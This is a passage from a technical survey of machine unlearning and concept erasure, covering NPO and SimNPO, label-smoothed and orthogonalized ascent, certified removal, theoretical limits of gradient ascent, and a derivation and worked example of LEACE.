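Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the comparison with the original model causes two problems. Since r starts at 1, every example starts with a weight of 1, so NPO behaves like plain ascent in the first epoch, when much of the damage to general performance occurs. The weight also depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, regardless of how likely the answer still is. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half, and close to zero for the answers the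 model had memorized most strongly.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length, |y|. If q is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the weight on the ascent gradient becomes

[2q^b / (1 + q^b)] · 1/|y|

The first factor now depends on q, the current probability of a typical token. With b = 1, the factor is 0.95 when q is 0.9 and 0.02 when q is 0.01, regardless of the probabilities the original model assigned. An answer that was unlikely to begin with gets a small update from the first step, and a long answer no longer outweighs a short one just because it has more tokens.

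In forgetting 5% of TOFU, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99, averaged over five runs, and general performance from 0.57 to 0.58. The original and retrained models both scored 0.62 on general performance. Both methods prevented collapse, but the model still lost much of what it was supposed to keep, which isn't apparent from the summary score for general performance. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set was 0.54 after SimNPO and 0.47 after NPO, compared with 0.97 after retraining.

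Fan and colleagues also ran a relearning test, fine-tuning each unlearned model on a fifth of the forget set for three epochs. Forget quality fell for both NPO and SimNPO, but more slowly for SimNPO. NPO was especially vulnerable to relearning on the shortest answers, which would be expected if it had unlearned those answers poorly.

### Label-smoothed ascent

NPO makes an answer less likely without training the model to give another in its place. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the lack of an explicit positive preference signal. Pang and colleagues add such a signal by pairing each forget example with K − 1 harmless texts, which come from similar examples in the retain set, another language model, or stock replies such as "I don't know."

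The weighting comes from label smoothing, a training technique that moves part of the target from the correct label to the others. The forget example gets the coefficient −(1 − r(K − 1)/K) and each harmless text gets −r/K, where r is the smoothing rate. A negative coefficient means gradient ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. Setting r = 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

The sign of r determines whether the model unlearns the harmless texts or trains on them. With K = 4 and r = 0.8, the coefficient is −0.4 for the forget example and −0.2 for each harmless text. With r = −0.8, the coefficients are −1.6 and +0.2. A negative r therefore amounts to gradient difference with a retain set chosen to resemble the forget set, which probably explains why the best values of r in the experiments were often negative.

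Pang and colleagues also derive a formula for the best rate, meaning the one that minimizes the length of the update. The formula does not measure forgetting, and they use it mainly to predict the rate's sign.

The method's largest gain was with OPT-2.7B, an open language model, on the task of forgetting 1% of TOFU. Forget quality rose from 0.054 under plain ascent to 0.405, but that test has only 40 questions. On Llama 2, the method brought no gain with texts from the retain set, though forget quality reached 0.27 with texts from GPT-4o-mini.

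The rest of the model was less well protected. After ascent on passages from a Harry Potter book, OPT's perplexity on ordinary text was about 10^71. It was still 670,000 in the best smoothed run, compared with 16 for ordinary gradient difference. One smoothed run had a perfect forgetting score but a perplexity of 6 × 10^72, so a high forgetting score is not evidence that the model still works. On MUSE News, the score for retained articles rose from 0 to 1.9, compared with 55 for a retrained model.

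### Orthogonalized gradients

If the retain gradient and the forget gradient were at right angles, a small step along one would leave the other loss almost unchanged. An earlier method, gradient surgery, enforces this at each step by subtracting from the ascent gradient its component along the retain gradient:

g_f − [(g_r · g_f)/(g_r · g_r)] g_r

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) uses a loss that pushes the gradients of the retain and forget losses toward being orthogonal. It adds a multiple of cos² ϑ to the retain loss, where ϑ is the angle between the two gradients, and has no ascent term. The penalty moves the weights to a region where training on the retain set does not reteach the forget set, and minimizing the retain loss then completes the unlearning. Differentiating the angle requires second derivatives, which makes each step slower, but automatic differentiation avoids storing the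 full matrix of them.

Mandal and Gottwald tested UNO on image generators by making them forget whole classes. On handwritten digits, they measured how long each method took until fewer than 2% of the generated images were ones. UNO took 0.055 seconds and their own version of gradient surgery took 1.0 seconds, with image quality close to the original model's. Plain ascent took 0.024 seconds but ruined the images. UNO's speed advantage over gradient surgery was much smaller on a large image model trained on ImageNet, at 6.4 seconds against 7.6. They did not apply UNO to language models.

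They also fine-tuned the unlearned generators on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, then counted how many generated images belonged to the forgotten class. For digits, UNO's count was 0.27 times that of a model retrained without the forgotten class. For male faces it was 1.36 times, so the UNO generator relearned them faster than the retrained model did. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images. The digit generator ruined by plain gradient ascent produced no images of the forgotten class after fine-tuning, which suggests that slow relearning can also be a sign of damage.

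### Maximizing the relearning delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn such a relearning test into the goal. They train the unlearned model on the forget set again, record at each step how far its error is above the error it would finally reach, and add up these gaps. A large total means slow relearning. Their update is

w ← αw + (1 − α)w₀ − η∇L_r + cη∇L_f

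where w₀ is a fresh set of random weights at each step, α is slightly below 1 and c is between 0 and 1. The last two terms are gradient difference with weak ascent. The first two shrink the old weights and add noise. If α were 0.999 and these two terms acted alone, 37% of the original weights would remain after 1,000 steps.

Unlike NPO's gradient, this shrinkage continues no matter how unlikely the answer has become. It affects all the weights, and training on the retain loss has to restore any useful knowledge the shrinkage erases.

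Tran and Woo's theory supports the method only loosely. They prove an upper limit on the delay and design the update to raise that limit, but raising it does not guarantee a longer delay. A high starting loss also increases the total, so damaging the model can improve its score. A model that matches the retrained one should also relearn at the same speed, rather than as slowly as possible.

When an image classifier had to forget a random 30% of its training data, its accuracy and privacy measures differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.024, compared with 0.050 for the best competing method. The noisy version and the ascent-only version did equally well, and combining them did not help. For forgetting whole classes, plain training on the retain set did as well as the noisy version.

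Tran and Woo added noise to an existing method for removing nudity from the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. With the noise, the model produced less nudity (the nudity score fell from 0.41 to 0.22) but relearned it slightly faster (the relearning delay fell from 538 to 524). They attribute the shorter delay to Adam, the training algorithm they had to use in place of plain gradient descent.

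### What a fading gradient leaves behind

NPO and SimNPO avoid collapse because their gradients fade as the answer becomes unlikely. Arguably, the same property prevents removal. Both losses depend on the weights only through the probabilities of the listed answers, so once those are low, the updates nearly stop. This happens even if the earlier layers still compute the answer and only the last step to the output has changed, in which case the answer would be suppressed rather than removed.

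*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) gives direct evidence that the updates stop early. In its tests of NPO-type methods, the forget gradient vanished while the tokens that carried the facts still had probabilities between 0.8% and 15%. Because NPO applies one weight to the whole answer, a single strongly suppressed token can halt the updates for all the others. The gradient fades in the same way in variants that add noise or perturbations during training.

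However, gradient difference ended in the same range even though its gradient doesn't fade, so fading alone cannot explain where these methods stop.

Fan and colleagues' results on MUSE News provide a further test. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original, and the other two columns show scores for its answers to questions. NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss here.

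| | Verbatim recall, forget set | Answers, forget set | Answers, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

At first sight, the NPO row fits the argument. The model can hardly continue the articles, even less than a retrained model can, yet it still answers most questions about them. Gradient difference reduced those answers to the retrained model's level, but it did more damage to performance on the retained articles.

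Other results fit less well. SimNPO's gradient also fades, but SimNPO removed more of the answers than NPO did, and on the MUSE books test it reduced them to zero. In the figures that Pang and colleagues reprint, NPO without a retain loss scored zero on all three news measures, so it destroyed the answers and everything else measured even though its gradient fades. The retain loss seems to have preserved the answers, perhaps because training on similar news articles maintains the ability to answer questions about the forgotten ones. The collapse also shows that NPO's weight alone does not always protect a model.

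A gradient that keeps its full size does not ensure removal either. Golatkar and colleagues found that an image classifier quickly relearned a class after plain ascent. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the fact that ascent and its reweighted variants, including NPO, lower the probability of particular answer tokens instead of removing the knowledge behind them. In their tests on TOFU, gradient difference went from forgetting too little to forgetting too much, and even the best reweighted method forgot too little on some examples and too much on others.

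## Whether gradient ascent reaches the retrained model

In one case, a single ascent step lands exactly on the retrained model. Let S_r and S_f be the losses summed over the retain set and the forget set, with any penalty on large weights counted in S_r. Training has minimized S_r + S_f, so at the trained weights the two gradients cancel:

∇S_r(w) = −∇S_f(w)

For a quadratic loss, Golatkar and colleagues' shortcut of dividing the retain gradient by its curvature reaches the minimum of S_r exactly. This is called a Newton step. Because the two gradients cancel, it is also an ascent step on the forget set, with the inverse of the curvature matrix H in place of the learning rate:

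w − H⁻¹ ∇S_r(w) = w + H⁻¹ ∇S_f(w)

In the four-point example, where H is 3, the step is one third of the forget gradient.

H sets only the length of the step when there is a single weight, but with more weights it also affects the direction. Suppose the forget gradient is 1 for each of two weights, and the retained data determine the first weight tightly (curvature 100) and the second loosely (curvature 1). The Newton step moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 1. Plain ascent moves both by the same amount, so no learning rate is right for both. In linear regression, plain ascent does point in the right direction if the forgotten example is orthogonal to all the retained ones. The retained data then contribute no curvature along that example's direction, so the weight penalty alone sets the length of the step.

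Computing H is impractical for a deep network. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) approaches the same target with many cheap steps. Its rule computes the forget gradient once, at the trained weights, and then keeps it fixed. To this it adds the change in the retain gradient since the start, estimated from a sample of the retain set. In the four-point example, with only the data point 1 as the sample, the rule is

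w ← w − η[3(w − 4) + 6]

The step at w = 4 is plain ascent, but later steps shrink and w settles at 2. One retained point is enough here only because every point's loss has the same curvature.

Zhao and colleagues derived how far other methods end up from the retrained model. Take linear regression with one forgotten example x_f, and gradient difference that minimizes S_r − cS_f. Its prediction for an input x differs from the retrained model's by

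c k(x) e / (1 − c k(x_f))

where e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example and k(x) = x · H⁻¹x_f measures how strongly a change aimed at x_f carries over to x. The gap grows without limit as c k(x_f) approaches 1, which happens soonest for unusual examples. Unless the retrained model already predicts the forgotten example perfectly, only c = 0 closes the gap for every input. Plain ascent does worse: where it has a stationary point at all, its gap is about as large as the predictions themselves.

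The Newton step is not exact outside linear regression either. Zhao and colleagues made a small digit classifier forget one digit and compared its logits on that digit with a reference model's. The typical difference was 0.73 after a Newton step and 0.04 after gradient difference. But they made the reference by training the original model further on the retain set, not by retraining from scratch, and the weight on the ascent term was only on the order of 0.001. Gradient difference was therefore almost the same procedure as the one that produced the reference.

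### Certified removal

When the loss isn't quadratic, a Newton step leaves a small error that can still reveal that the deleted example was in the training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues illustrate this in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) with a linear model in which each training example has its own feature. The weight on that feature is zero unless the example was in the training data. If a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.001, anyone who inspects the model can still tell that the example was there.

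Their solution is to hide the error in noise, which has to go in before training:

1. Draw a random vector b and add b · w to the training loss. Train to the exact minimum.
2. When a deletion request comes, take the Newton step.
3. Compute an upper limit on the length of the retain gradient that is left over, and add it to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds a fixed budget, retrain from scratch with a new b.

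If the leftover gradient is u, the same weights would be the exact result of retraining with the random vector b − u instead of b. An observer doesn't know the random vector, and if the noise is wide compared with u, both values are almost equally likely. The weights therefore give almost no evidence about whether they came from removal or from retraining, which is the (ε, δ) condition for approximate unlearning. With Gaussian noise, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of each entry of b must be about 4.4 times the limit on the leftover gradient. For least-squares regression the leftover gradient is zero, so the step needs no noise and the removal is exact.

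The argument requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys. With a suitable weight penalty, such a loss has a single minimum, so a small leftover gradient means the weights are close to the retrained ones. In a deep network, the gradient can be zero at many points, and retraining without the deleted example might end in a different valley from the original model's. Guo and colleagues list removal from non-convex models as unsupported.

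They could still use the method on the last layer of a deep network. For scene recognition, they took features from a network trained on public images and fitted linear classifiers to a million private images. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could handle over 10,000 removals before retraining, each taking less than half a second. When the features also came from private data, they trained the feature network with differential privacy. On images of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1, this reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when the whole network was trained with differential privacy.

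According to *SoK*, most later certified methods for non-convex losses fine-tune the model with added noise and limit the size of each gradient, so that enough noisy steps bring the distributions of unlearned and retrained models together. Gradient ascent works differently, and nobody has derived such a guarantee for the plain ascent that researchers run on language models.

### One ascent step in a two-layer network

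*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves a positive result for a small non-convex model. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. It sorts inputs into two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and training changes only the hidden layer's weights.

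The proof builds on earlier work about what happens when such a network trains for a very long time. Once it classifies every example correctly, its weights turn towards a solution of another problem: find the smallest weights for which y times the output is at least 1 on every example. More exactly, they approach a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. At such a point, up to scale,

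w = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i)

where f is the network's output and each λ_i is a number that is zero or positive. The weights are thus a sum with one term per training example. Ascent on an example moves the weights against that example's term, and a step of the right size deletes the term.

The remaining sum covers only the retained examples. It is close to a solution for the retained data if its terms don't need to change, which requires the examples to be nearly orthogonal. The theorem assumes that every input has a squared length within 10% of 1, and that the inner product of any two inputs is at most ε_d/(4mn), where m is the number of examples, n is the number of hidden units, and ε_d is at most 0.01. With 1,000 examples and 100 hidden units, this limit is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Random vectors would need more than 10¹⁵ dimensions to be that close to orthogonal.

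Unlearning counts as successful if the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as some point that approximately satisfies the KKT conditions for the retained data. The theorem guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 82ε_d/m between the two. Matching the retrained model requires this, since retraining also ends near such a point, but a network can have many such points, so the unlearned and retrained weights may be near different ones. For linear classifiers the solution is unique, and Melamed and colleagues prove that the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as the retrained ones.

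The guarantee can also be weak enough for the original model to meet it without any unlearning. If all m examples contribute about equally to the weights, the original model already has a cosine similarity of about 1 − 1/(2m) with the model obtained by deleting one example's term. The theorem guarantees a higher similarity only when ε_d is below about 0.006.

The right step size depends on λ_i, so forgetting several examples at once requires a separate coefficient for each. In a test with ten examples in 1,000 dimensions, step sizes far from the correct one increased the KKT error. Melamed and colleagues also show that, for data drawn from two opposite Gaussian clusters, the model can remain accurate on new data after the step.

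### Tests against 100 retrained models

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested the method on real images, using ResNet-9, a small image network, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For every setting, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), a measure from *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). A margin measures how strongly a model favors the correct class for an image over the other classes. Each image has 100 margins from the unlearned models and 100 from the retrained ones, and KLoM is the KL divergence between these two distributions, which is zero when they match. They reported the 95th percentile over images, separately for the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of unseen images, because the average can be low even when a minority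 of images have a high KLoM.

KLoM follows the definition of unlearning as a match between distributions of models, but it compares only the models' outputs on given images, so information could remain in the weights without affecting the score. It also takes a lot of compute, because the margin distributions became stable only with about 80 models or more.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. They chose three of the sets at random. For the other six, they used a matrix of how much each training image influences the model's prediction on every other image, and picked the images that stood out most along the matrix's first or second principal component. They ran plain ascent with 35 combinations of learning rate and duration, and ascent followed by descent on the retain set with 48 combinations.

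Most runs either barely moved the model or broke it. On influential images from the first component, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On random images, some ascent runs brought the forget set closer to the retrained models but damaged the model significantly. The best results at a useful size came from forgetting 100 images from the second component, where some runs with descent improved the forget score without breaking the model. These runs took about 25% as much compute as full retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

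For ten random images, a few runs of plain ascent also seemed to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". Someone who tries enough settings will find one with a good KLoM score, but computing that score requires retraining, as does finding the right stopping point in the four-point example. *Attribute-to-Delete* had also found that different images unlearn at different rates, so one stopping time may not suit a whole forget set.

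The choice of dataset can make an ineffective unlearning method look good. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the original and retrained models were almost indistinguishable on the forget set even when it made up 10% of the data, so a method that left the original model unchanged would appear to match the retrained one.

### The right score on a random forget set

Suppose the forget set is a random sample of the training data. To a model retrained without it, these are simply unseen examples from the same source as the test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how far the retrained model's accuracy on the two can differ:

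Pr[|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−2|F| t²)

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. For 500 examples, a difference of 10 percentage points or more has a probability below 0.0001. For 100 examples the limit is 27%, and for ten it says nothing.

Driving accuracy on a random forget set towards zero is therefore a mistake. If a classifier gets 99% of its training images right and 92% of new ones, unlearning should leave it with about 92% accuracy on the forget set. Jang and colleagues follow the same principle for language models, stopping when the score on the forget set falls to the average score on unseen text.

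Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude from the lemma and their experiments that ascent cannot unlearn random sets without degrading the model. But the lemma alone only gives the score that a retrained model would have. It doesn't rule out that a short run of ascent could reach that score with little harm elsewhere.

### When ascent moves the wrong way

Their result on logistic regression concerns the direction of the updates. For tractability they replace the logistic loss with an exponential one, e^(−w) for an example whose feature and label agree, and they add a penalty λw²/2. The examples fall into groups that share nothing with each other, and all examples in a group pull on the same weight. If a group makes up a share s of the data, its weight settles where

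s e^(−w) = λw

For example, suppose 49 of 100 training examples belong to one group and λ is 0.1. Someone asks to delete four examples from the group and six others. Retraining on the remaining 90 raises the group's share from 49% to 50%. Gradient difference with a = 1, which Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call descent-ascent, leaves an effective share of 10%, the group's 50% share of the retained examples minus its 40% share of the deleted ones.

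| Model | Effective share | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 1.315 |
| Retrained | 0.50 | 1.327 |
| Descent-ascent | 0.10 | 0.567 |

The retrained weight is slightly above the original one, but descent-ascent lowers the weight from the start. Stopping early can't help with this weight, because every step takes it further from the retrained value. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens for a range of group sizes, and show numerically that it does for a range of partial correlations between the forgotten and retained examples.

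Two choices in the setup contribute to the result. First, the loss gives the ten forgotten examples as much total weight as the 90 retained ones. If the ascent term had less than a fortieth of that weight, the solution in this example would lie between the original and the retrained model's weight, although leaving the term out would be better still. Second, the penalty stays constant relative to the average loss. If its total strength stayed fixed when the data shrank, as Zhao and colleagues assume, retraining would lower the model's weight to 1.267, and ascent would start in the right direction but overshoot.

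In a non-convex model, later training on the retain set may not repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a classifier with two weights and 14 data points, four of them at the same place, and two of those four must be forgotten. Under descent-ascent, the gradients of the two forgotten points cancel those of the two retained ones, as if all four were gone. The model moves to a different minimum, where it misclassifies both retained points, while a retrained model stays at the original minimum and makes only one error. Ordinary training cannot leave the new minimum. A different weighting of the two terms would fix this example, but they point out that a similar counterexample exists for any weighting.

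The theory covers only these simple models, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments on ResNet-9 are consistent with correlation causing the failure, but they didn't measure how the damage varies with the strength of the correlation.

### How much the data overlap

The positive theorem and the negative results are compatible because they make nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Melamed and colleagues | Mavrothalassitis and colleagues |
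|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly orthogonal | Correlated, or ordinary images |
| Ascent | One step, with the right size for each example | Up to ten passes, with a shared learning rate |
| Standard of success | Direction close to some approximate solution for the retained data | Outputs that match those of 100 retrained models |

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, give a formula that connects the two cases. For linear regression with random noise, they prove that after ascent on one example x_f, the expected squared error on a retained example x exceeds the retrained model's by about

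C (x · x_f)²

where C depends on the forgotten example, the noise and the length of the run, but not on x. For orthogonal examples the extra error is close to zero, and it grows with the square of the overlap. When they deleted the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier by ascent, accuracy fell furthest below the retrained model's on the digits with representations closest to those of 9.

Training on the retain set may hide this damage without repairing it. Dolgova and Stich study a related method that trains on random labels for the forget set. They prove that adding the full retain set can restore correct predictions on every retained example and still leave errors on new inputs that resemble the forgotten ones.

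Language models are much closer to the correlated case, since the texts to forget and the texts to keep share words, grammar and facts. Zhao and colleagues computed overlap scores for a Llama model with 1 billion weights before any unlearning. The scores were only modest predictors of which retained examples would change most (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49), and no better than simpler measures such as each example's loss. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues conclude that no family of methods they reviewed, including gradient ascent, matches a model retrained without the forget set.

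### The order of training

Developers train language models in stages, which creates a further obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models have more weights than the data can determine, so they end with different weights. Ascent on the same forget set then multiplies the part of the difference between their weights that lies along the forgotten data by a factor above 1 at every step (1.1 in the four-point example). The models' predictions therefore separate exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model.

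Long runs would still fail if retraining also followed each model's original order, which would give each model its own target. The two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the models keep separating. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, and it doesn't show whether a short run could succeed.

Yu and colleagues tested short unlearning runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. With plain ascent, all five models forgot least when that dataset had come last. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the dataset had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. SimNPO did not always show this pattern, but its results also varied with the order.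 Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't know the order of its training stages, so they cannot correct for it.

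## Least-squares concept erasure: the formula and its derivation

Gradient ascent has no general guarantee for language models. Erasing a concept from a model's representations is a narrower problem with an exact solution. Let x be a representation and z its concept label. The task is to find an edit r that changes x as little as possible on average, such that no linear classifier can predict z from r(x).

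The second requirement is linear guardedness. A linear predictor computes scores b + Ax, one for each class, where A is a matrix and b a vector. Linear guardedness holds if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every input the same scores. This must be true for every loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of two score vectors never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines (a common kind of linear classifier) are all convex.

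### Earlier linear methods

Early attempts removed directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten such directions from GloVe, a collection of word vectors. A linear classifier could still tell male-associated words from female-associated ones 80.7% of the time.

Their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from labeled data. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the component of every representation that lies along the classifier's weights, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than chance. On GloVe, classifier accuracy fell to 54.4% after 10 rounds and 49.3% after 35. The drawback is that every round deletes at least one dimension, along with any other information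 stored there. For representations from BERT, a language model from 2018, they used 300 classifiers.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat the task as a game between a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions and a linear predictor trained to predict the label from what remains. For linear regression, they found the exact solution, which is to delete the direction given by the covariance between representation and label. They found no exact solution for classification, so their method, RLACE, relaxes the problem and alternates gradient steps between the projection and the predictor. On BERT, RLACE needed to delete only one direction, compared with about 100 for INLP, but the search is slow and only approximately achieves guardedness.

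The same paper tested a more direct approach, fine-tuning BERT against a classifier trained to predict gender from its representations. By the end of training, that classifier's accuracy was close to chance, but a newly trained one recovered gender more than 99% of the time.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) requires no iterative training. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, compute the covariance of every coordinate of the representation with every label and use a singular value decomposition to delete the directions with the largest covariance. Finding the projection for a set of BERT representations took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP. However, SAL also damages other information. Shao and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the original representations often no longer works on the edited ones and has to be retrained. They attribute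 the same problem to INLP.

For a concept with two values, mean projection is even simpler. It deletes the direction from one class mean to the other. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that it guards about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining space less. Mean projection and SAL were both introduced without a proof of guardedness. *LEACE* proved that both achieve it, provided that SAL deletes enough directions, and then found the edit that does the least damage.

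### Equal means, zero covariance and guardedness

The proof uses a cycle of implications to show that three conditions are equivalent: linear guardedness holds, all classes have the same mean representation, and every coordinate of x has zero covariance with every label.

If all the classes have the same mean μ, no linear predictor beats the best constant one. For any linear predictor Ax + b, the loss on a given class is a convex function of the input x, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the class is at least its value at the class mean. Since every class mean is μ, the predictor's total loss is at least that of giving every input the constant scores b + Aμ.

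Now suppose that guardedness holds, and consider cross-entropy in particular. Write z_j = 1 if an example belongs to class j and 0 otherwise, and let π_j be the share of examples in class j. The best constant predictor gives each class the probability π_j. As in the analysis of gradient ascent, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the list of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. At A = 0, the gradient for row j of A is therefore

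E[(π_j − z_j) x] = −Cov(z_j, x)

If this covariance were nonzero, a small step against the gradient would bring the loss below that of the best constant predictor. Guardedness rules that out, so every covariance must be zero.

The last step is a short calculation. For coordinate i of the representation,

Cov(x_i, z_j) = π_j (E[x_i | class j] − E[x_i])

Every class has some members, so π_j is positive, and the covariance is therefore zero exactly when the mean of class j equals the overall mean.

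This theorem is about expected loss, so it doesn't limit accuracy in the same way. Suppose a representation is a single number and the two classes are the same size. Every example in class A has the value 0. In class B, 90% of the examples have the value 1 and 10% have the value −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression gives every example a probability of 50%. But a classifier that assigns values above 0.5 to class B and the rest to class A is correct on 95% of the examples.

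*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about rankings, that a linear score can rank one class above the other even when the classes have equal means. Ordinary training on the same data would not find such a score, because a classifier that fully minimizes a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, gives everyone the same score.

### The formula

LEACE considers edits of the form r(x) = Px + b, with a matrix P and a vector b. Let C be the matrix of covariances between x and z, with one row per coordinate and one column per class. The covariance between r(x) and z is then PC, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when

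PC = 0

Many matrices satisfy this, including P = 0, which deletes everything. LEACE is the one that minimizes the mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖². Let μ be the mean of x and V its covariance matrix. The edit takes five steps:

1. Center the representation by subtracting μ.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by V^(−1/2). The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated with each other and each has variance 1.
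3. Keep only the part that lies in the directions that covary with z. These are the directions spanned by the columns of V^(−1/2) C.
4. Unwhiten this part by multiplying by V^(1/2).
5. Subtract the result from x.

If Π is the orthogonal projection used in step 3, the whole edit is

r(x) = x − V^(1/2) Π V^(−1/2) (x − μ)

When x has no variance in some direction, V^(−1/2) doesn't exist and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

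No other affine edit does better, which we can show one output coordinate at a time. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and it must be uncorrelated with z and as close as possible to the original x_i. We can rotate the whitened coordinates so that the first few span the directions that covary with z and the others have no covariance with it. The original x_i is also a weighted sum of these rotated coordinates. Since they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared difference between two such sums is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Guardedness requires the weights on the first few coordinates to be zero. The error is then smallest when the other weights are the same as in x_i, so the formula leaves them unchanged.

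The derivation solves for each coordinate separately, so the same edit is optimal however the errors in different coordinates are weighted. *LEACE* proves this for every squared distance that comes from an inner product. The edit leaves the mean of the representations unchanged.

For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies. If c is the difference between the two class means, then

r(x) = x − [cᵀV⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀV⁻¹c)] c

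The vector V⁻¹c points in the same direction as the weights of the least-squares classifier for the concept. The bracketed term is that classifier's score, up to scale. The edit moves x along c, which is parallel to the difference in class means, until the score is neutral. Mean projection uses c both to compute the score and as the direction of the edit. INLP with a least-squares classifier uses V⁻¹c for both, so the class means generally still differ after one round.

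*MidSteer* (2026) shows that when x has mean zero and identity covariance, whitening does nothing and LEACE is the same as deleting the component along a single concept direction, a common technique for steering generative models. The two methods differ only when the coordinates of x are correlated or have unequal variances.

### A worked example

Let x₂ and z each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let x₁ = x₂ + z. There are four equally likely points. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

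V = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The class means are (1, 0) for z = 1 and (−1, 0) for z = −1, so they differ only in the first coordinate.

Take the point (2, 1). It needs no centering. The whitening matrix is

V^(−1/2) = [[0.894, −0.447], [−0.447, 1.342]]

which sends the point to (1.342, 0.447). The whitened direction that covaries with z is (0.894, −0.447), which has length 1. The point's component along it is also 1, so the part to remove is (0.894, −0.447) itself. Unwhitening turns this into (1, 0), and subtracting it from (2, 1) gives (1, 1).

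In general, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), while the orthogonal projection that deletes the difference in means sends it to (0, x₂). One round of INLP with a least-squares classifier, also shown in the table, deletes the component along (1, −1).

| z | Original | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | One round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
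| 1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Mean squared change | | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

After LEACE, each remaining position contains one point with each label, so no information about z is left. The orthogonal projection also removes all of it, but with twice the mean squared change. One round of INLP changes the points less, but the class means still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A second round would remove the only direction left and send every point to zero, for a total mean squared change of 3.

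### Why the best projection is oblique

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the line or plane it projects onto. INLP, RLACE and SAL use orthogonal projections partly for this reason. But the condition PC = 0 fixes only the directions that P must send to zero, so we can still choose the line or plane the points land on, and a good choice can reduce the change further.

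In the example, any eraser has to delete the direction (1, 0). The orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero. However, x₂ is correlated with x₁ and contains no information about z, so it can serve as an estimate of x₁. LEACE sets the first coordinate to this estimate, which projects x obliquely onto the diagonal. More generally, LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear estimate from the parts of x that are uncorrelated with the concept.

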